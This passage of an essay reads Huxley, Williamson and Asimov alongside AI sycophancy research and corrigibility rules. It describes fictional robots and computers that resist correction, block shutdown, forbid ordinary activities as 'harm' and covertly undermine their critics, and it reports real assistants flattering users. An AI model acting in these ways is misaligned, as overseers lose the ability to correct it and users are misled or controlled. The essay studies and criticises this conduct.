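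The World State resembles Nozick's experience machine, but its people really do operate the lifts and mend the rockets, and they know what *soma* is. They lose least on his first point, about actually doing things, and most on his second, about being a certain sort of person, because somebody else has decided what sort of person each of them will be.

David Pearce, a British philosopher who wants to abolish suffering with biotechnology, thinks that Huxley rigged the comparison. *Soma* gives a shallow, stupefying pleasure, and Pearce sees no reason why engineered happiness should be like that. He would rather people were born with a higher baseline of well-being and still had better and worse days above it, so that they remained curious, affectionate and able to notice when something was wrong. On this view, Huxley's readers dislike the World State because it is stupid, but mistakenly blame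 its happiness.

Pearce's objection is a good one to the novel as an argument against happiness. It also takes complaint seriously, since a fall from delight to mere pleasure can still serve as a warning. But the warning would work only if the fall made people do something about its cause. Pearce also leaves open who sets the baseline. An engineer who could choose how much a bad government would bother people would have the same power as Mond, even if the drug were better.

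### John was conditioned too

Mond's most troubling remark comes when he and John argue over whether belief in God is natural. "One believes things because one has been conditioned to believe them," Mond says. John got his ideas of love and honour from Shakespeare, and his ideas of guilt from a religion whose rites include whipping young men. He chose neither, any more than a Beta chose to be glad about being a Beta, and readers who side with him did not choose their values either.

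Mond is right that the origin of John's standards does not make them correct. But the same is true of Mond's standards, so his point cannot show that happiness is the right aim. If all standards have an origin, having one does not count against any of them, and they have to be compared on other grounds.

One difference is that John gets to compare his standards with the World State's. He argues with its ruler and keeps his beliefs, though he cannot defend all of them. The World State prevents its citizens from making such comparisons by banning the books, exiling the doubters and suppressing the biology paper. Mond might say that ordinary citizens would find *Othello* meaningless anyway, and he is probably right about most of them, but in that case he has no need to lock it up.

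The other difference is what the conditioning is for. The director explains that the state used to teach Deltas to love flowers so that they would pay to travel to the countryside. They did travel, but flowers are free, and "a love of nature keeps no factories busy". So the state taught them to hate flowers and to love country sports that need a lot of equipment. As far as anyone can tell, Deltas were just as happy before the change. If people can be made happy with either arrangement, their happiness gives the ruler no reason to prefer one, so some other purpose decides, in this case selling sports equipment. A parent or teacher can also shape a child for selfish reasons, but a child is usually shaped by several people who disagree with one another, while in the World State only the state does the shaping.

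### What people say about the machine

Philosophers long treated Nozick's machine as a near-decisive case because they assumed almost everyone would turn it down. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?*, Felipe De Brigard (2010) suspected that people might refuse simply because they preferred the life they already had, which psychologists call status quo bias. So he reversed the story, asking participants to imagine learning that they had been living in such a machine all along and to say whether they wanted to leave it.

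When he told them that in real life they were prisoners in a maximum-security prison, nearly nine in ten chose to stay in the machine. But when he told them that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, only about half chose to leave. If contact with reality mattered most, nearly all of them should have left.

Dan Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!*, thought that De Brigard's version had the same bias in the opposite direction. When Weijers asked people something close to Nozick's original question, about five in six refused the machine. To make neither option the status quo, he then asked about a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and had most of his happy moments there. A little over half said the stranger should choose the machine.

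Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) varied the device in Nozick's experience machine thought experiment. Roughly three in ten of their participants would connect to a machine, just over half would take a pill with similar effects on their experience, and almost nine in ten would take a pill that improved how well they functioned. Some of the resistance to Nozick's machine is therefore to the tanks and electrodes. But the high figure for the last pill gives Nozick some support, because it suggests that people care about what they can do as well as how they feel.

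These were surveys of imaginary choices, and small changes in wording changed the answers a great deal. Still, the results suggest that readers who feel certain they would hate the World State may feel that way partly because it isn't the world they live in. The same bias would keep a Beta loyal to the World State, so it doesn't favour either side. Every experiment also asked people to make a choice or to recommend one for somebody else. Mond says that humanity chose stability after a terrible war, but nobody now living in his state was given a choice.

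### When users approve of the wrong thing

Companies that make AI assistants ask users to rate their satisfaction with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and developers can use these ratings to train the model to give the kinds of replies people liked. So it is possible to check, on a small scale, whether satisfaction and harm go together.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's assistant Claude during one week of December 2025. The four researchers, two of whom worked at Anthropic, looked for conversations that could lead users to hold false beliefs, make moral judgments that were not really their own, or act against their values. Another Claude model rated the conversations on a four-level scale, and in a test sample more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's.

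Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the assistant did things like confirm a delusion or make up information, occurred in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe cases of any kind occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

The researchers then examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a larger share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. When the harm seemed to have occurred, ratings depended on its kind. Users who had sent messages the assistant wrote for them and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me", gave ratings well below average. Users who had come to believe something false, such as that the authorities were watching them, gave above-average ratings. They mostly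 went on believing it, and some had ended relationships because of it.

So users seem to give low ratings when they have noticed the harm. This is partly a result of the method, because the researchers used regret as one sign that an action was harmful. Also, people who rate conversations may not be typical, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a franker reply. The study shows that users' approval did not reveal when they had been misled, but it cannot show that they prefer being misled.

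Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program that learns to predict which replies people like and is then used to guide an assistant's training. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt the assistant into taking over the user's judgment, collected 32 replies to each, and looked at the ones the preference model scored highest. Picking those replies made the assistant neither much better nor much worse in this respect. That is mildly reassuring, since this training did not push the assistant towards making people dependent, but it did not discourage that behaviour either, and the researchers describe their grader as noisy.

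Their definition of harm has a gap. They count people as disempowered if they have inaccurate beliefs, make value judgments that are not true to their values, or act against those values. A Beta knows she is a Beta, holds the values she was taught in her sleep, and acts on them. The researchers do say that people have to discover their values for themselves, which would rule out sleep-teaching, but a transcript of a conversation with her would not show where her values came from.

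### Flattery

The evidence on flattery is experimental, so it can show cause and effect. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first compared 11 AI models with human advisers. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than the humans did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from an internet forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts where readers had decided that they had. The models took the poster's side 51% of the time. The models included GPT-4o and others that are now old, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

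They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. Each participant considered a quarrel and got a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behaviour. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel from the forum. In the third, they spent eight turns discussing a real quarrel of their own with an AI. The table gives the effect of the flattering reply compared with the critical one, in points on a seven-point scale.

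| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends | Rated quality of the reply | Likelihood of coming back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with replies in a warm or a neutral style (804 people) | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined quarrel, with replies labelled as human or AI (801 people) | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Own quarrel, live chat (800 people) | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

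People became surer that they were right and less willing to apologize, and they thought more highly of the flattering adviser. In the second experiment, participants trusted a reply less if they thought an AI had written it, but it swayed them just as much. Many described the flattering AI as objective, fair or honest, mistaking a defect for a good quality as Vashti did with her symphonies.

The table supports one conclusion less firmly than the others. In the imagined quarrels, the forum's readers had judged that the person was in the wrong, so feeling more in the right was a mistake, at least by their judgment. In the live chats, nobody knew who was in the right. Some participants may have been blaming themselves too much, and agreement could have been good advice for them. The experiment shows that flattery changed people's judgment, but only the imagined cases suggest that the change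 was a mistake. The experiment also had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval when Cheng and colleagues tried them. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people humbler.

Mond sets out to make people content with their own behaviour. Nobody in these experiments had that aim, but a company that trained its model on ratings like these would be rewarding it for the same result.

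### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Among other changes, the company had added a reward signal in training based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

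Before the launch, the standard tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they could not put a number on the feeling. The company launched the update anyway and later said this was the wrong call.

*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that users complained within days that the model had become fawning. OpenAI, which was monitoring early use and feedback, concluded by Sunday that something was wrong and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, 28 April.

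Users' approval had helped cause the fault, and users' complaints then helped expose it, most likely because the two were based on different things. Someone who clicks a thumbs-up is judging one reply, and a pleasant reply is easy to like. The people who complained were judging the model's general behavior, which they could compare with the version they had used only days earlier. OpenAI could also compare it with its published rules, which already discouraged flattery. Neither comparison would have helped much if the model had become a little more flattering every month for ten years, or if users had never known another version, which is the position of everyone born in the World State.

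OpenAI said in its first statement about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and would instead give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should catch cases where someone sends an angry message on the assistant's advice and regrets it the next morning. It would miss cases where someone has happily believed something false for years, and Mond's subjects are very satisfied over the long term. OpenAI's other promise, to block a launch if testers judge against it even when the ratings look good, comes closer to the problem because it gives a say to people who are not judging replies by how much they enjoyed them.

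## Williamson, 1947 to 1980: robots ordered to keep people from harm

Jack Williamson, an American who began writing for science fiction magazines in 1928, wrote about robot rulers in *With Folded Hands* (1947), *The Humanoids* (1949) and *The Humanoid Touch* (1980). The robots have no appetite for power and work without rest for human happiness. Unlike Mustapha Mond, who knows what his subjects have lost and thinks the trade worthwhile, they don't realize that people are giving anything up, because safety is the only thing people could lose that the robots' order mentions.

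### A free trial

*With Folded Hands* first appeared in the July 1947 issue of *Astounding Science Fiction*. Underhill, the main character, sells household robots in the small town of Two Rivers, and they are not very good. To make his own robot put the plates back on the table, he has to repeat "set table" slowly, at the right pitch. Walking home one afternoon, he finds a new building on a vacant lot. In its window is a small black robot, which its makers call a humanoid, more graceful than any he has seen. A sign there displays the Prime Directive that governs all humanoids: "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm."

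No human being works for the company. The humanoids sell themselves, with a glossy booklet and a free trial in every home. The customer signs over all his property in return for permanent service. A humanoid calls on Underhill to explain these terms. In a sweet voice, it suggests that he consult his lawyer and tells him that he really has no choice.

That evening Underhill finds a humanoid in his kitchen and orders it out. It answers that Mrs. Underhill accepted the demonstration, so it cannot leave unless she asks it to. His wife, Aurora, wants it to stay. She has been cleaning rooms for lodgers to pay for their daughter's music lessons, and now the humanoid has cooked dinner, given the lesson and done her hair.

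Underhill then loses his business. One of the salesmen resigns because his humanoid tells him he doesn't have to work any more, and a customer wants her money back on last week's robot. The bank, impressed by the new company's deposit, calls in Underhill's loans. He spends his last cash on toys to sell, but the humanoids are already giving toys away. Judges and attorneys with humanoid assistants settle his bankruptcy in a few days, and a humanoid bulldozes his shop.

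The humanoids don't have to deceive or threaten anyone in Two Rivers to take over, and Aurora's pleasure at the start is real. A free trial is a reasonable way to sell a vacuum cleaner because customers can return it if they find a fault. The humanoids provide the dinners first and impose the prohibitions later. By the time people discover what is wrong with the humanoids, they are running the bank, the courts and the police.

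### How the prohibitions follow

Underhill learns more from Sledge, the sick old man who rents the room over his garage and turns out to have invented the humanoids. Sledge describes life on his home planet, Wing IV, after the humanoids took over. William Stoddard's *Perfect Servants* (2006), an essay comparing Williamson with Isaac Asimov, lists what happens to Aurora. Sledge's account and Stoddard's list together cover most of the prohibitions, each of which follows readily from the directive.

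| What people may no longer do | How it follows from the directive |
|---|---|
| Drive | Human drivers have accidents |
| Cook | Kitchens contain knives and hot surfaces |
| Read novels | Novels are about unhappy people in danger |
| Play active sports | Players get hurt |
| Do scientific research | Laboratories can produce new dangers |
| Drink as much as they like | Alcohol is harmful |
| Run a business | The humanoids do it better, and nobody needs the income |
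| Open a door, or shave | Service includes every task |
| Commit suicide | Death is a harm |
| Go on hating the humanoids | Hatred makes people unhappy and threatens the service |

Most of these come from the duty to guard, and the business and the door come from the duty to serve. The duty to obey has almost no effect. When Underhill asks for door knobs so he can get into his own bathroom without calling a robot, the humanoid tells him human beings do not need to open doors.

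A person deciding whether to climb a mountain weighs what the climb is worth to them against the chance of an accident multiplied by how bad it would be. The humanoids' directive gives the climb no value, so they forbid it however small the risk. This is a clear case of a value error, because they would forbid the climb even if they estimated the danger accurately. Better information would make things worse by revealing small risks in activities they had thought safe.

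Early in Williamson's story, on the evening after he first sees the humanoids, Underhill gets a hammer and nails from his basement workshop and mends a sagging screen on the kitchen door with a neat diagonal brace. He is whistling by the time he finishes. Later the humanoids rebuild the house, and he finds the workshop behind a door he cannot open. They plainly want him to be happy, and a humanoid would have mended the screen better, but they don't take into account that he enjoyed doing it himself. When Sledge finally tries to amend the directive, he wants to give people freedom to work and play, to risk their lives if they please, and "to choose and take the consequences".

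Sledge also blames the humanoids' superiority for people's despair. They are better than anyone at swimming, chess, singing and archaeology, so he thinks nothing is left worth doing. This is the weaker half of his complaint, because computers have beaten the best human chess players for decades and people still enjoy playing each other. Losing to a machine seems bearable as long as the player can keep playing and somebody cares about the result. Underhill was no master carpenter either, and he stopped because of the locked door.

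### Why nobody could correct them

Sledge was a young physicist on Wing IV when he published a few pages of mathematics about the forces inside atoms, and the military saw no harm in them. He later found that they showed how to build a weapon whose beams could explode ore under the ground and the gold fillings in people's teeth. Scientists abroad apparently found this too. The war that followed, probably set off by a laboratory accident that one side mistook for an attack, killed nearly everyone on the planet.

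Afterwards he designed robots to clear the rubble. He wanted to give them permanent commands that would stop anyone from using them for war or crime. Politicians and soldiers on the ruined planet were already asking for unrestricted robots to loot other worlds. He fled to an empty island, where he built the humanoids and the Central, the single brain that controls them all. He thought the worst fault of the older robots was that people could tamper with them, so he designed the Central to protect itself and the directive from all human meddling, including his own.

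For years Sledge thought he had succeeded, and he assumed that everyone was grateful except a few people whose aims had been thwarted. Then a man crossed the mountains around the Central with a gun, shouted that he had come to set men free, and shot at him. When Sledge asked about the man's hatred, the humanoids told him that many people had needed brain surgery, drugs or hypnosis before they could be happy under the directive, and that others had tried to kill him before.

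The humanoids don't seem to have been hiding the operations, but Sledge had never asked about them. Surveys, if anyone had done them, would have shown contented planets, because the humanoids treated discontented people until they were content. The number of operations was probably a better record of complaint than anything the patients would say afterwards. The officials in *The Machine Stops* who refused requests for euthanasia had the same kind of figure. Neither authority treated its figure as a sign that something was wrong with its aims.

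Sledge toured the planet in his private spacecraft, saw how people were living, and went back to change the directive. To protect himself, he had ordered the humanoids never to interfere with him, touch him or enter the place where he was unless he asked. They stopped him anyway, because the rule protecting the directive took precedence over that order. They explained that once he wanted to alter the directive, he was as dangerous as any other man.

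Preventing misuse and allowing correction pull against each other because, from inside the machine, they look alike. In both cases a human being arrives and wants to change its orders. A machine that could reliably tell a Sledge from a looter would need to know which changes were improvements, and if it knew that, its orders would hardly need correcting. Sledge had several other designs open to him, and each has a cost:

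| Who can change the directive | If the directive is wrong | If someone wants to use the robots for war |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (Sledge's choice) | The error is permanent | They fail |
| Anyone | Whoever notices can fix it | They succeed |
| Sledge alone | He can fix it, if he notices | They go after Sledge |
| Several people, who must all agree | They can fix it slowly | They must win over or coerce all of them |
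| Nobody, but a few people can switch the robots off | People can end it, then must manage without the robots | They can disable the robots but not command them |

The third design would have made Sledge the only person able to correct the humanoids at the time when his judgment was least reliable, a drawback he was in no position to see. By his own account, grief and guilt had left him almost insane when he did this work, and he had lost his faith in human beings. The last design looks attractive because a thief would gain so little from it, but it would not help much in a society like Forster's, where switching off the Machine also switches off the air.

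If a permanent mistake and a stolen robot army would be equally disastrous, locking the design is the better choice only when theft is more likely than a mistake. Sledge had just seen what people do with weapons, and he seems not to have considered that his nine words of instruction might be wrong. He also locked the directive before anybody had lived under it. Sledge was the only person near the Central, and his immunity kept him from finding out what the service was like. He could have run the robots on a few planets for ten years with the directive open to change, visited the people there, and then locked it. He would still have had to weigh the two risks, but he would have been less likely to make a mistake permanent.

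He had no working way to correct the humanoids, and nothing he tried afterwards made up for that. He attacked the Central three times and never got close. He published his physics on other planets so that their people could defend themselves, but the humanoids judged that people with such dangerous knowledge needed protection most, and came sooner. By the time he reaches Two Rivers, he plans to destroy Wing IV with a beam aimed from a kitchen table 109 light years away.

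### The operation

The beam fails. Sledge had been immune to the humanoids as long as he asked them for nothing, but he falls gravely ill, and according to Writing Atlas' summary of *With Folded Hands*, they force him to accept their service to get treatment. When Underhill visits him in hospital, he is healthier and quite cheerful. The humanoids have told him that a brain tumour made him imagine he was their creator.

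This goes further than an adaptive preference, because Sledge is wrong about his own life as well as changed in what he wants. He was also the last person who could have testified that the humanoids were not doing what their inventor intended.

A humanoid drives Underhill home. He tells it that he has found he is perfectly happy and that it won't need to operate on him. Then he sits with his hands folded, because there is nothing left to do.

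Underhill stops resisting the service, but he lies about being happy. Fear is therefore another reason a population might not complain. It differs from the others because Underhill, unlike Vashti or a Beta, remembers exactly what he has lost, and a ruler could still learn it from him by making it safe to speak.

The humanoids regard the operation as medical care and do not mean to frighten anybody. But the friends of each successfully treated patient learn to keep quiet, so people will show less unhappiness as the humanoids treat it more reliably. The number of operations, from which Sledge could once have judged how bad things were, would start to fall, and this would look like progress.

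### The converted narrator

Williamson wrote *With Folded Hands* without consulting John W. Campbell, the editor of *Astounding*. Campbell liked it and wanted a sequel, as Williamson recalled in a 1983 interview with John Tibbetts, published as *Wonder's Child*. The sequel became the novel *The Humanoids* (1949).

*The Humanoids* takes place about ninety years later on another planet, where the physicist Clay Forester is working on a secret weapon for a war that everyone expects. The humanoids arrive to prevent the war. When the chief of staff asks how, a humanoid explains that their agents have been preparing for ten years. The general has just choked on some water, and the humanoid moves the glass and the pitcher out of his reach.

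The humanoids impose the same prohibitions, but they also end the threat of war, a large benefit to weigh against the loss of tobacco and private cars. When Forester's wife Ruth complains of boredom, they give her euphoride, a drug that makes her happy but takes away most of her mind. Forester joins a band of rebels with psychic powers, such as moving from place to place by thought, and tries to reach the Central and change the directive. Meanwhile, Frank Ironsmith, a clerk from his laboratory, is helping the humanoids build a new brain with psychic powers.

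In the novel, the rebels' powers do not defeat the robots, contrary to some accounts. Forester fails, and the inventor, here named Mansfield, kindly explains to him why the humanoids are right. Forester is still not persuaded, so the humanoids treat him against his will. He wakes thirty years later and can no longer see any reason to resist. The rebels' leader now agrees with him, and the humanoids are preparing to carry their service to another galaxy.

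The confusion about the ending comes from Larry McCaffery's *An Interview with Jack Williamson* (1991). McCaffery asked whether Campbell had inspired the robots' defeat by psychic powers, and Williamson said that conclusion was Campbell's idea. Campbell was interested in Joseph Rhine's experiments on such powers at Duke University, and Williamson read Rhine's books and half believed them for a few days. But Williamson then described a different ending from the one in the question. He was partly convinced that nothing could destroy perfect machines, and he had planned for the humanoids to learn the powers themselves and use them to brainwash everyone. The story would end as a tragedy, told from the point of view of people brainwashed into thinking they were happy.

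Readers have disagreed about the ending of *The Humanoids*. More than thirty years later, Williamson remembered reviews in about fifty newspapers and said that no two reviewers read the ending the same way. He was surely exaggerating, but later critics do disagree. Kirkus Reviews' notice of a 1996 edition, which also contained the first story, finds the novel the more hopeful of the two. The SF Encyclopedia's entry *Williamson, Jack* finds a suggestion in the novel that the humanoids are contriving to force people to rise above their condition. Stoddard thinks Williamson may mean the favourable ending either seriously or as grim irony, like the end of Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

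The narrator of Forster's story tells readers that the music has got worse, so they can be sure of it. *The Humanoids* follows Forester, whom the humanoids alter, so its readers have no such assurance. A man would say that he used to be angry and now sees he was mistaken whether wise doctors had cured him of a lifelong bitterness or clever machines had brainwashed him. If readers of the whole book cannot agree which of these happened to Forester, a survey of people like him could not settle it.

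The available evidence about Forester's treatment comes from outside his present state of mind. He refused it while he still could, and the humanoids went ahead. That shows they wronged him, but not whether he is now better off, since people sometimes resist a treatment and are later right to be glad of it. Ruth, who recovers from euphoride, comes closest to the judge Mill wanted, someone who has known both conditions. She then leaves Forester for Ironsmith, the humanoids' ally. Her choice counts in the humanoids' favour only if the reader trusts her recovery.

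Williamson had mixed feelings about the ambiguity of *The Humanoids*. He told Tibbetts that ambiguity was not really bad, but told McCaffery that the ending was unsatisfactory and the novel not a complete artistic success. He tried to work out an alternative in *The Humanoid Touch*. According to the SF Encyclopedia, the ambiguity disappears from this last book, set in the far future at the end of the Galaxy, where the humanoids' euphoria is compulsory but impossible to perceive.

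### The crib

Williamson traced the feeling behind these stories to his first three years, which he spent on a ranch high in the Sierra Madre of Mexico. The house had a mud floor, curtains for doors, and scorpions. His mother was afraid that a scorpion would sting him or a mountain lion would carry him off, so she kept him in a crib his father had built, and he later judged that she kept him there too long. He told McCaffery that he felt frustrated and overprotected by people "whom I couldn't hate because I loved them." He recognized the crib's influence on *With Folded Hands* only much later. When he wrote the story, he was consciously working with the idea of the atomic bomb and a fragment of a story about an astronaut whose robot companion was tougher than he was.

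This doesn't count against the story, since people can learn something true from an unhappy childhood. It does suggest why readers find the humanoids so much harder to dismiss than a hostile robot. The humanoid in Underhill's kitchen means well and cooks excellent dinners, and his wife is happy.

But the crib is easier to defend than the humanoids' service. The scorpions were a real danger that a baby couldn't judge. Parents also expect to stop protecting a child, and a good parent teaches the child to manage alone and is pleased when it happens. The humanoids have no plan to hand anything back. Underhill begins the story able to run a business and mend a door, and they treat each skill he loses as one more task he no longer has to do.

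### Is the story about government?

In *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"*, written for the Libertarian Futurist Society after it honoured the story in 2018, Stoddard compares the humanoids' directive with Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. Under those laws, a robot must not injure a human being or let one come to harm, must obey orders that do not conflict with the first law, and must protect itself where this conflicts with neither. Stoddard thinks the two sets of rules make the same basic points but produce opposite results because the writers disagreed about the state. In his view, Williamson looks at Asimov's own robots from a different angle, showing economic planning as its opponents saw it, while Asimov shows it as its supporters did. The humanoids take over all private property and run everything as a single enterprise, which is what classical socialists wanted the state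 to do. One of the rebels in *The Humanoids* speaks of the worth, dignity and rights of each individual.

Asimov's first law also forbids a robot to let someone come to harm through inaction, and it takes priority over obedience. A robot that applied it as strictly as the humanoids apply theirs would also have to lock the workshop. Whether a rule against harm produces a helpful servant or a jailer depends heavily on what counts as harm and how small a risk counts, and neither writer specified these in the rule.

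The political reading fits less well. The humanoids win in Two Rivers with advertising, a free trial, giveaway prices and a large bank deposit, as a company with unlimited money would drive out its competitors. No government brings them there, and nobody votes for them. A reader worried about monopolies could find as much support in the story as a libertarian can. Williamson gave Tibbetts a broader explanation, calling the humanoids a metaphor for society, which limits individual freedom more and more as technology comes to drive it. Although he called himself an individualist, he told McCaffery that total freedom could be as destructive as total control, and that the West had exaggerated the freedom of the individual.

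*The Humanoids* also interested Marvin Minsky, a founder of the artificial intelligence laboratory at MIT. Frederik Pohl, a friend who wrote several novels with Williamson, reported in a 1978 introduction that Minsky had asked to meet Williamson and told him the book was his candidate for the best nontechnical description of how real artificial intelligence was likely to operate. The remark is second-hand, and it is unclear which part of the description Minsky meant. It would be more interesting if he was thinking of how literally the robots follow their directive and how Central is protected, rather than of the robots' competence.

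In a 2024 column for *Asimov's Science Fiction*, the veteran science fiction writer Robert Silverberg called *With Folded Hands* probably the best story ever written about robots. He suggested that Optimus, the humanlike robot that Elon Musk's company Tesla is developing, was bringing the story's humanoids into being, along with their worst drawbacks. Optimus resembles them mostly in its body. The humanoids are dangerous because one brain runs all of them, they own everything, and nobody can change their orders. These traits don't depend on what a machine looks like, or on whether it has a body at all.

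### Wouldn't a clever servant know better?

An obvious objection is that humanoids intelligent enough to run a planet would surely notice that people need some risk and some work, and would arrange for them to have both.

The humanoids know that many people are miserable under their care, because they keep having to operate on these people. When Sledge comes back to change the directive, they understand him well enough to stop him. He had made the directive the basis of all the Central's reasoning, so the Central uses whatever it learns about human beings to carry the directive out. Knowing that people long for danger, for example, would help it predict who is about to run away.

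People know that someone can understand what is good for others and not act on it. A tobacco company can employ excellent psychologists who understand why smokers want to quit, and use their findings to sell cigarettes. The same can happen with an AI system. The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 could no doubt have written a sensible essay on why flattery is bad for people, but it flattered them anyway.

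The objection is stronger against Sledge's method than against machines in general. He wrote one sentence and wired it into the humanoids. Developers today train systems on enormous amounts of human writing and then on people's judgments of particular replies, so a system might acquire an idea of harm that includes boredom and humiliation. A system that acted on that idea would not behave like a humanoid. Whether training makes a system act on what it understands is a factual question, and we can't settle it by observing that the system discusses harm fluently.

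If the humanoids came to see that people need adventure, they might schedule some, much as Mond issues a monthly dose of artificial fear. In the SF Encyclopedia's reading of *The Humanoids*, the robots force people to grow, which is something like this improved version. Forester would then be better provided for than Underhill, but still unable to refuse. Understanding people better might improve nearly everything the humanoids do, but it would not by itself give anybody the power to stop them.

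### What developers write now

Companies that make AI systems now publish rules on both of Sledge's problems. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, which sets out the values and priorities it tries to train into its models. When someone wants help with something legal that endangers only themselves, Anthropic wants Claude to weigh their welfare but generally favor their autonomy. That means taking into account the value of a climb to the climber as well as the risk of an accident. Anthropic also considers moralizing disrespectful and needless caution a real downside.

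Anthropic asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining people's ability to oversee, retrain or shut down AI systems. Its reason is that training is imperfect, so a model might have mistaken values without being aware of it. As Sledge learned too late, somebody needs to be able to find and fix such mistakes. Claude may disagree openly and refuse to take part in something it finds wrong, but it should not lie, sabotage the work or try to escape.

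The constitution also covers misuse, where it departs furthest from Sledge's design. Sledge treated refusing a bad order and resisting a change of orders as one problem and used the same safeguard for both. Anthropic separates them. If Claude has strong evidence that someone has stolen it, Anthropic wants it to stop helping, but still not to resist being retrained or switched off.

One drawback is that a thief who is free to retrain the model can presumably train the refusals away, so Anthropic has to keep thieves out by other means, such as computer security and the law. Those can fail, but people can repair them afterwards, whereas Sledge could not repair the Central. The arrangement also leaves the power to correct the model mainly with Anthropic. Claude's users have to rely on the company's judgment, much as the people of Wing IV would have had to rely on Sledge's if his immunity had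 worked.

The 2025 versions of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for its models, cover the same matters. The assistant may tell a user that a plan seems unwise, but the decision remains the user's. It must not adopt aims of its own such as preserving itself, avoiding shutdown or gathering resources. The humanoids protect themselves, resist being stopped and collect everyone's property because each of these helps them to serve and obey and guard men from harm. A ban on such aims therefore has to hold even when breaking it would help the system do its job.

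Written rules for an AI model work only if training produces the behaviour they describe. Sledge had an explicit rule that the humanoids must never interfere with him, and they kept it for years while nothing tested it. When he went into the tower to change the relays, he discovered that their order to protect people ranked higher. A developer can look for such conflicts earlier by putting a model in situations where being helpful or preventing harm would mean evading correction, and seeing what it does. Such a test would have revealed the problem with the humanoids if someone had run it before their directive was locked against changes.

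## Asimov, Jones and Levin, 1950 to 1975: rulers that expect revolt

Sledge could not change the humanoids' orders, so he tried to destroy the brain that controlled them, but they had prepared for this. Between 1950 and 1975, Isaac Asimov, D. F. Jones and Ira Levin also wrote about rulers that prepare for revolt. Three of their four rulers fall anyway, one only in a sequel, but how they fall does not settle whether they deserved to.

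### The Machines' small mistakes

In "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), four computers called the Machines plan the world economy of 2052, one for each region of the earth. They obey the Three Laws of Robotics, so they cannot willingly harm people. War, famine and unemployment have ended. People don't have to take the Machines' advice, but they follow it because it is good.

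Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, has noticed some minor failures. World Steel has overproduced by 20,000 tons, the Mexican Canal is two months late, mercury production has dropped at Almaden in Spain, and a food plant at Tientsin has laid off workers. A Deseret News (2026) article that starts from the story describes the Machines as beginning to glitch. Byerley fears this too, and asks for help from Susan Calvin, who has spent her life studying how robots behave.

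Byerley has already tried the obvious checks. Vincent Silver, research director of the company that makes the Machines, has told him that no human can inspect one, because mathematicians designed a brain, used it to design a more complicated brain, and so on for ten steps. Byerley then had Silver's staff give a Machine the steel figures and ask it what had gone wrong, and it replied, "The matter admits of no explanation." Bad data seemed unlikely, because a Machine rejects any figure that doesn't fit the others, such as an average July temperature of 57 degrees Fahrenheit in Iowa.

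That left disobedience. Several of the people involved belong to the Society for Humanity, an association of powerful men who hate taking instructions from computers. Byerley thinks they are ignoring the Machines' advice on purpose, to discredit them, and he plans to outlaw the Society and remove its members from every responsible post. Calvin tells him he has it backwards. She reasons as follows:

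1. The Machines don't make mistakes, and nobody can feed them false data. Byerley has already accepted both points.
2. Nobody can usefully disobey them either. When an executive departs from a Machine's advice, the Machine learns how far and in which direction he tends to stray. It then skews its next answer by just enough that his disobedience brings him back to the best course.
3. So the losses are neither accidents nor sabotage, and the Machines must have intended them.
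4. The Machines work for all of humanity, so for them the law against harming a human being becomes a law against harming humanity.
5. Economic disruption harms humanity most, and the likeliest cause of it would be the destruction of the Machines. Their first duty is therefore to preserve themselves.
6. The people who have lost out are the ones who want to be rid of the Machines. Each has lost influence and not much else, because a Machine may hurt someone only as much as it must to protect a greater number.

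Rama Vrasayana ran an iodine plant until a more efficient one opened in the same city. The Machine had approved the new plant without warning him to modernize. He now works there as an engineer, with less pay and responsibility, and Byerley hears no complaint from him. The regional official who tells Byerley this says he has no complaints himself. Another official is glad about the trouble at Almaden, because the northern company that ran the mines is selling them to local people.

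If Calvin is right, the Machines have dealt with a political movement without arresting anybody, by causing its members setbacks that look like ordinary business losses.

### Why Byerley cannot check it

Byerley objects that Calvin is guessing. She agrees, but says he had better rely on a guess based on a lifetime's experience with robots.

Byerley has no easy way to test Calvin's theory. He can't inspect a Machine, and when he questioned one it declined to explain. Calvin treats that refusal as support for her theory. She points out that the Machine did not deny having an explanation, and thinks it withheld one because people would be hurt to learn how little they decide. She predicts that if Byerley moves against the Society, he will run into trouble at every turn. But a politician who tries to ban an association of industrialists will run into trouble anyway, so her theory will fit whatever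 happens.

After a cave-in, Francisco Villafranca, the engineer in charge of the canal, insisted that he had followed the Machine's instructions. His superiors put his figures through the Machine again, got a different answer and concluded that he had made a mistake. On Byerley's theory, Villafranca ignored good advice, while on Calvin's he followed bad advice. Neither of them mentions that a printed copy of the original answer would have shown which was true. His superiors relied on the Machine's second answer to judge what it had first told him.

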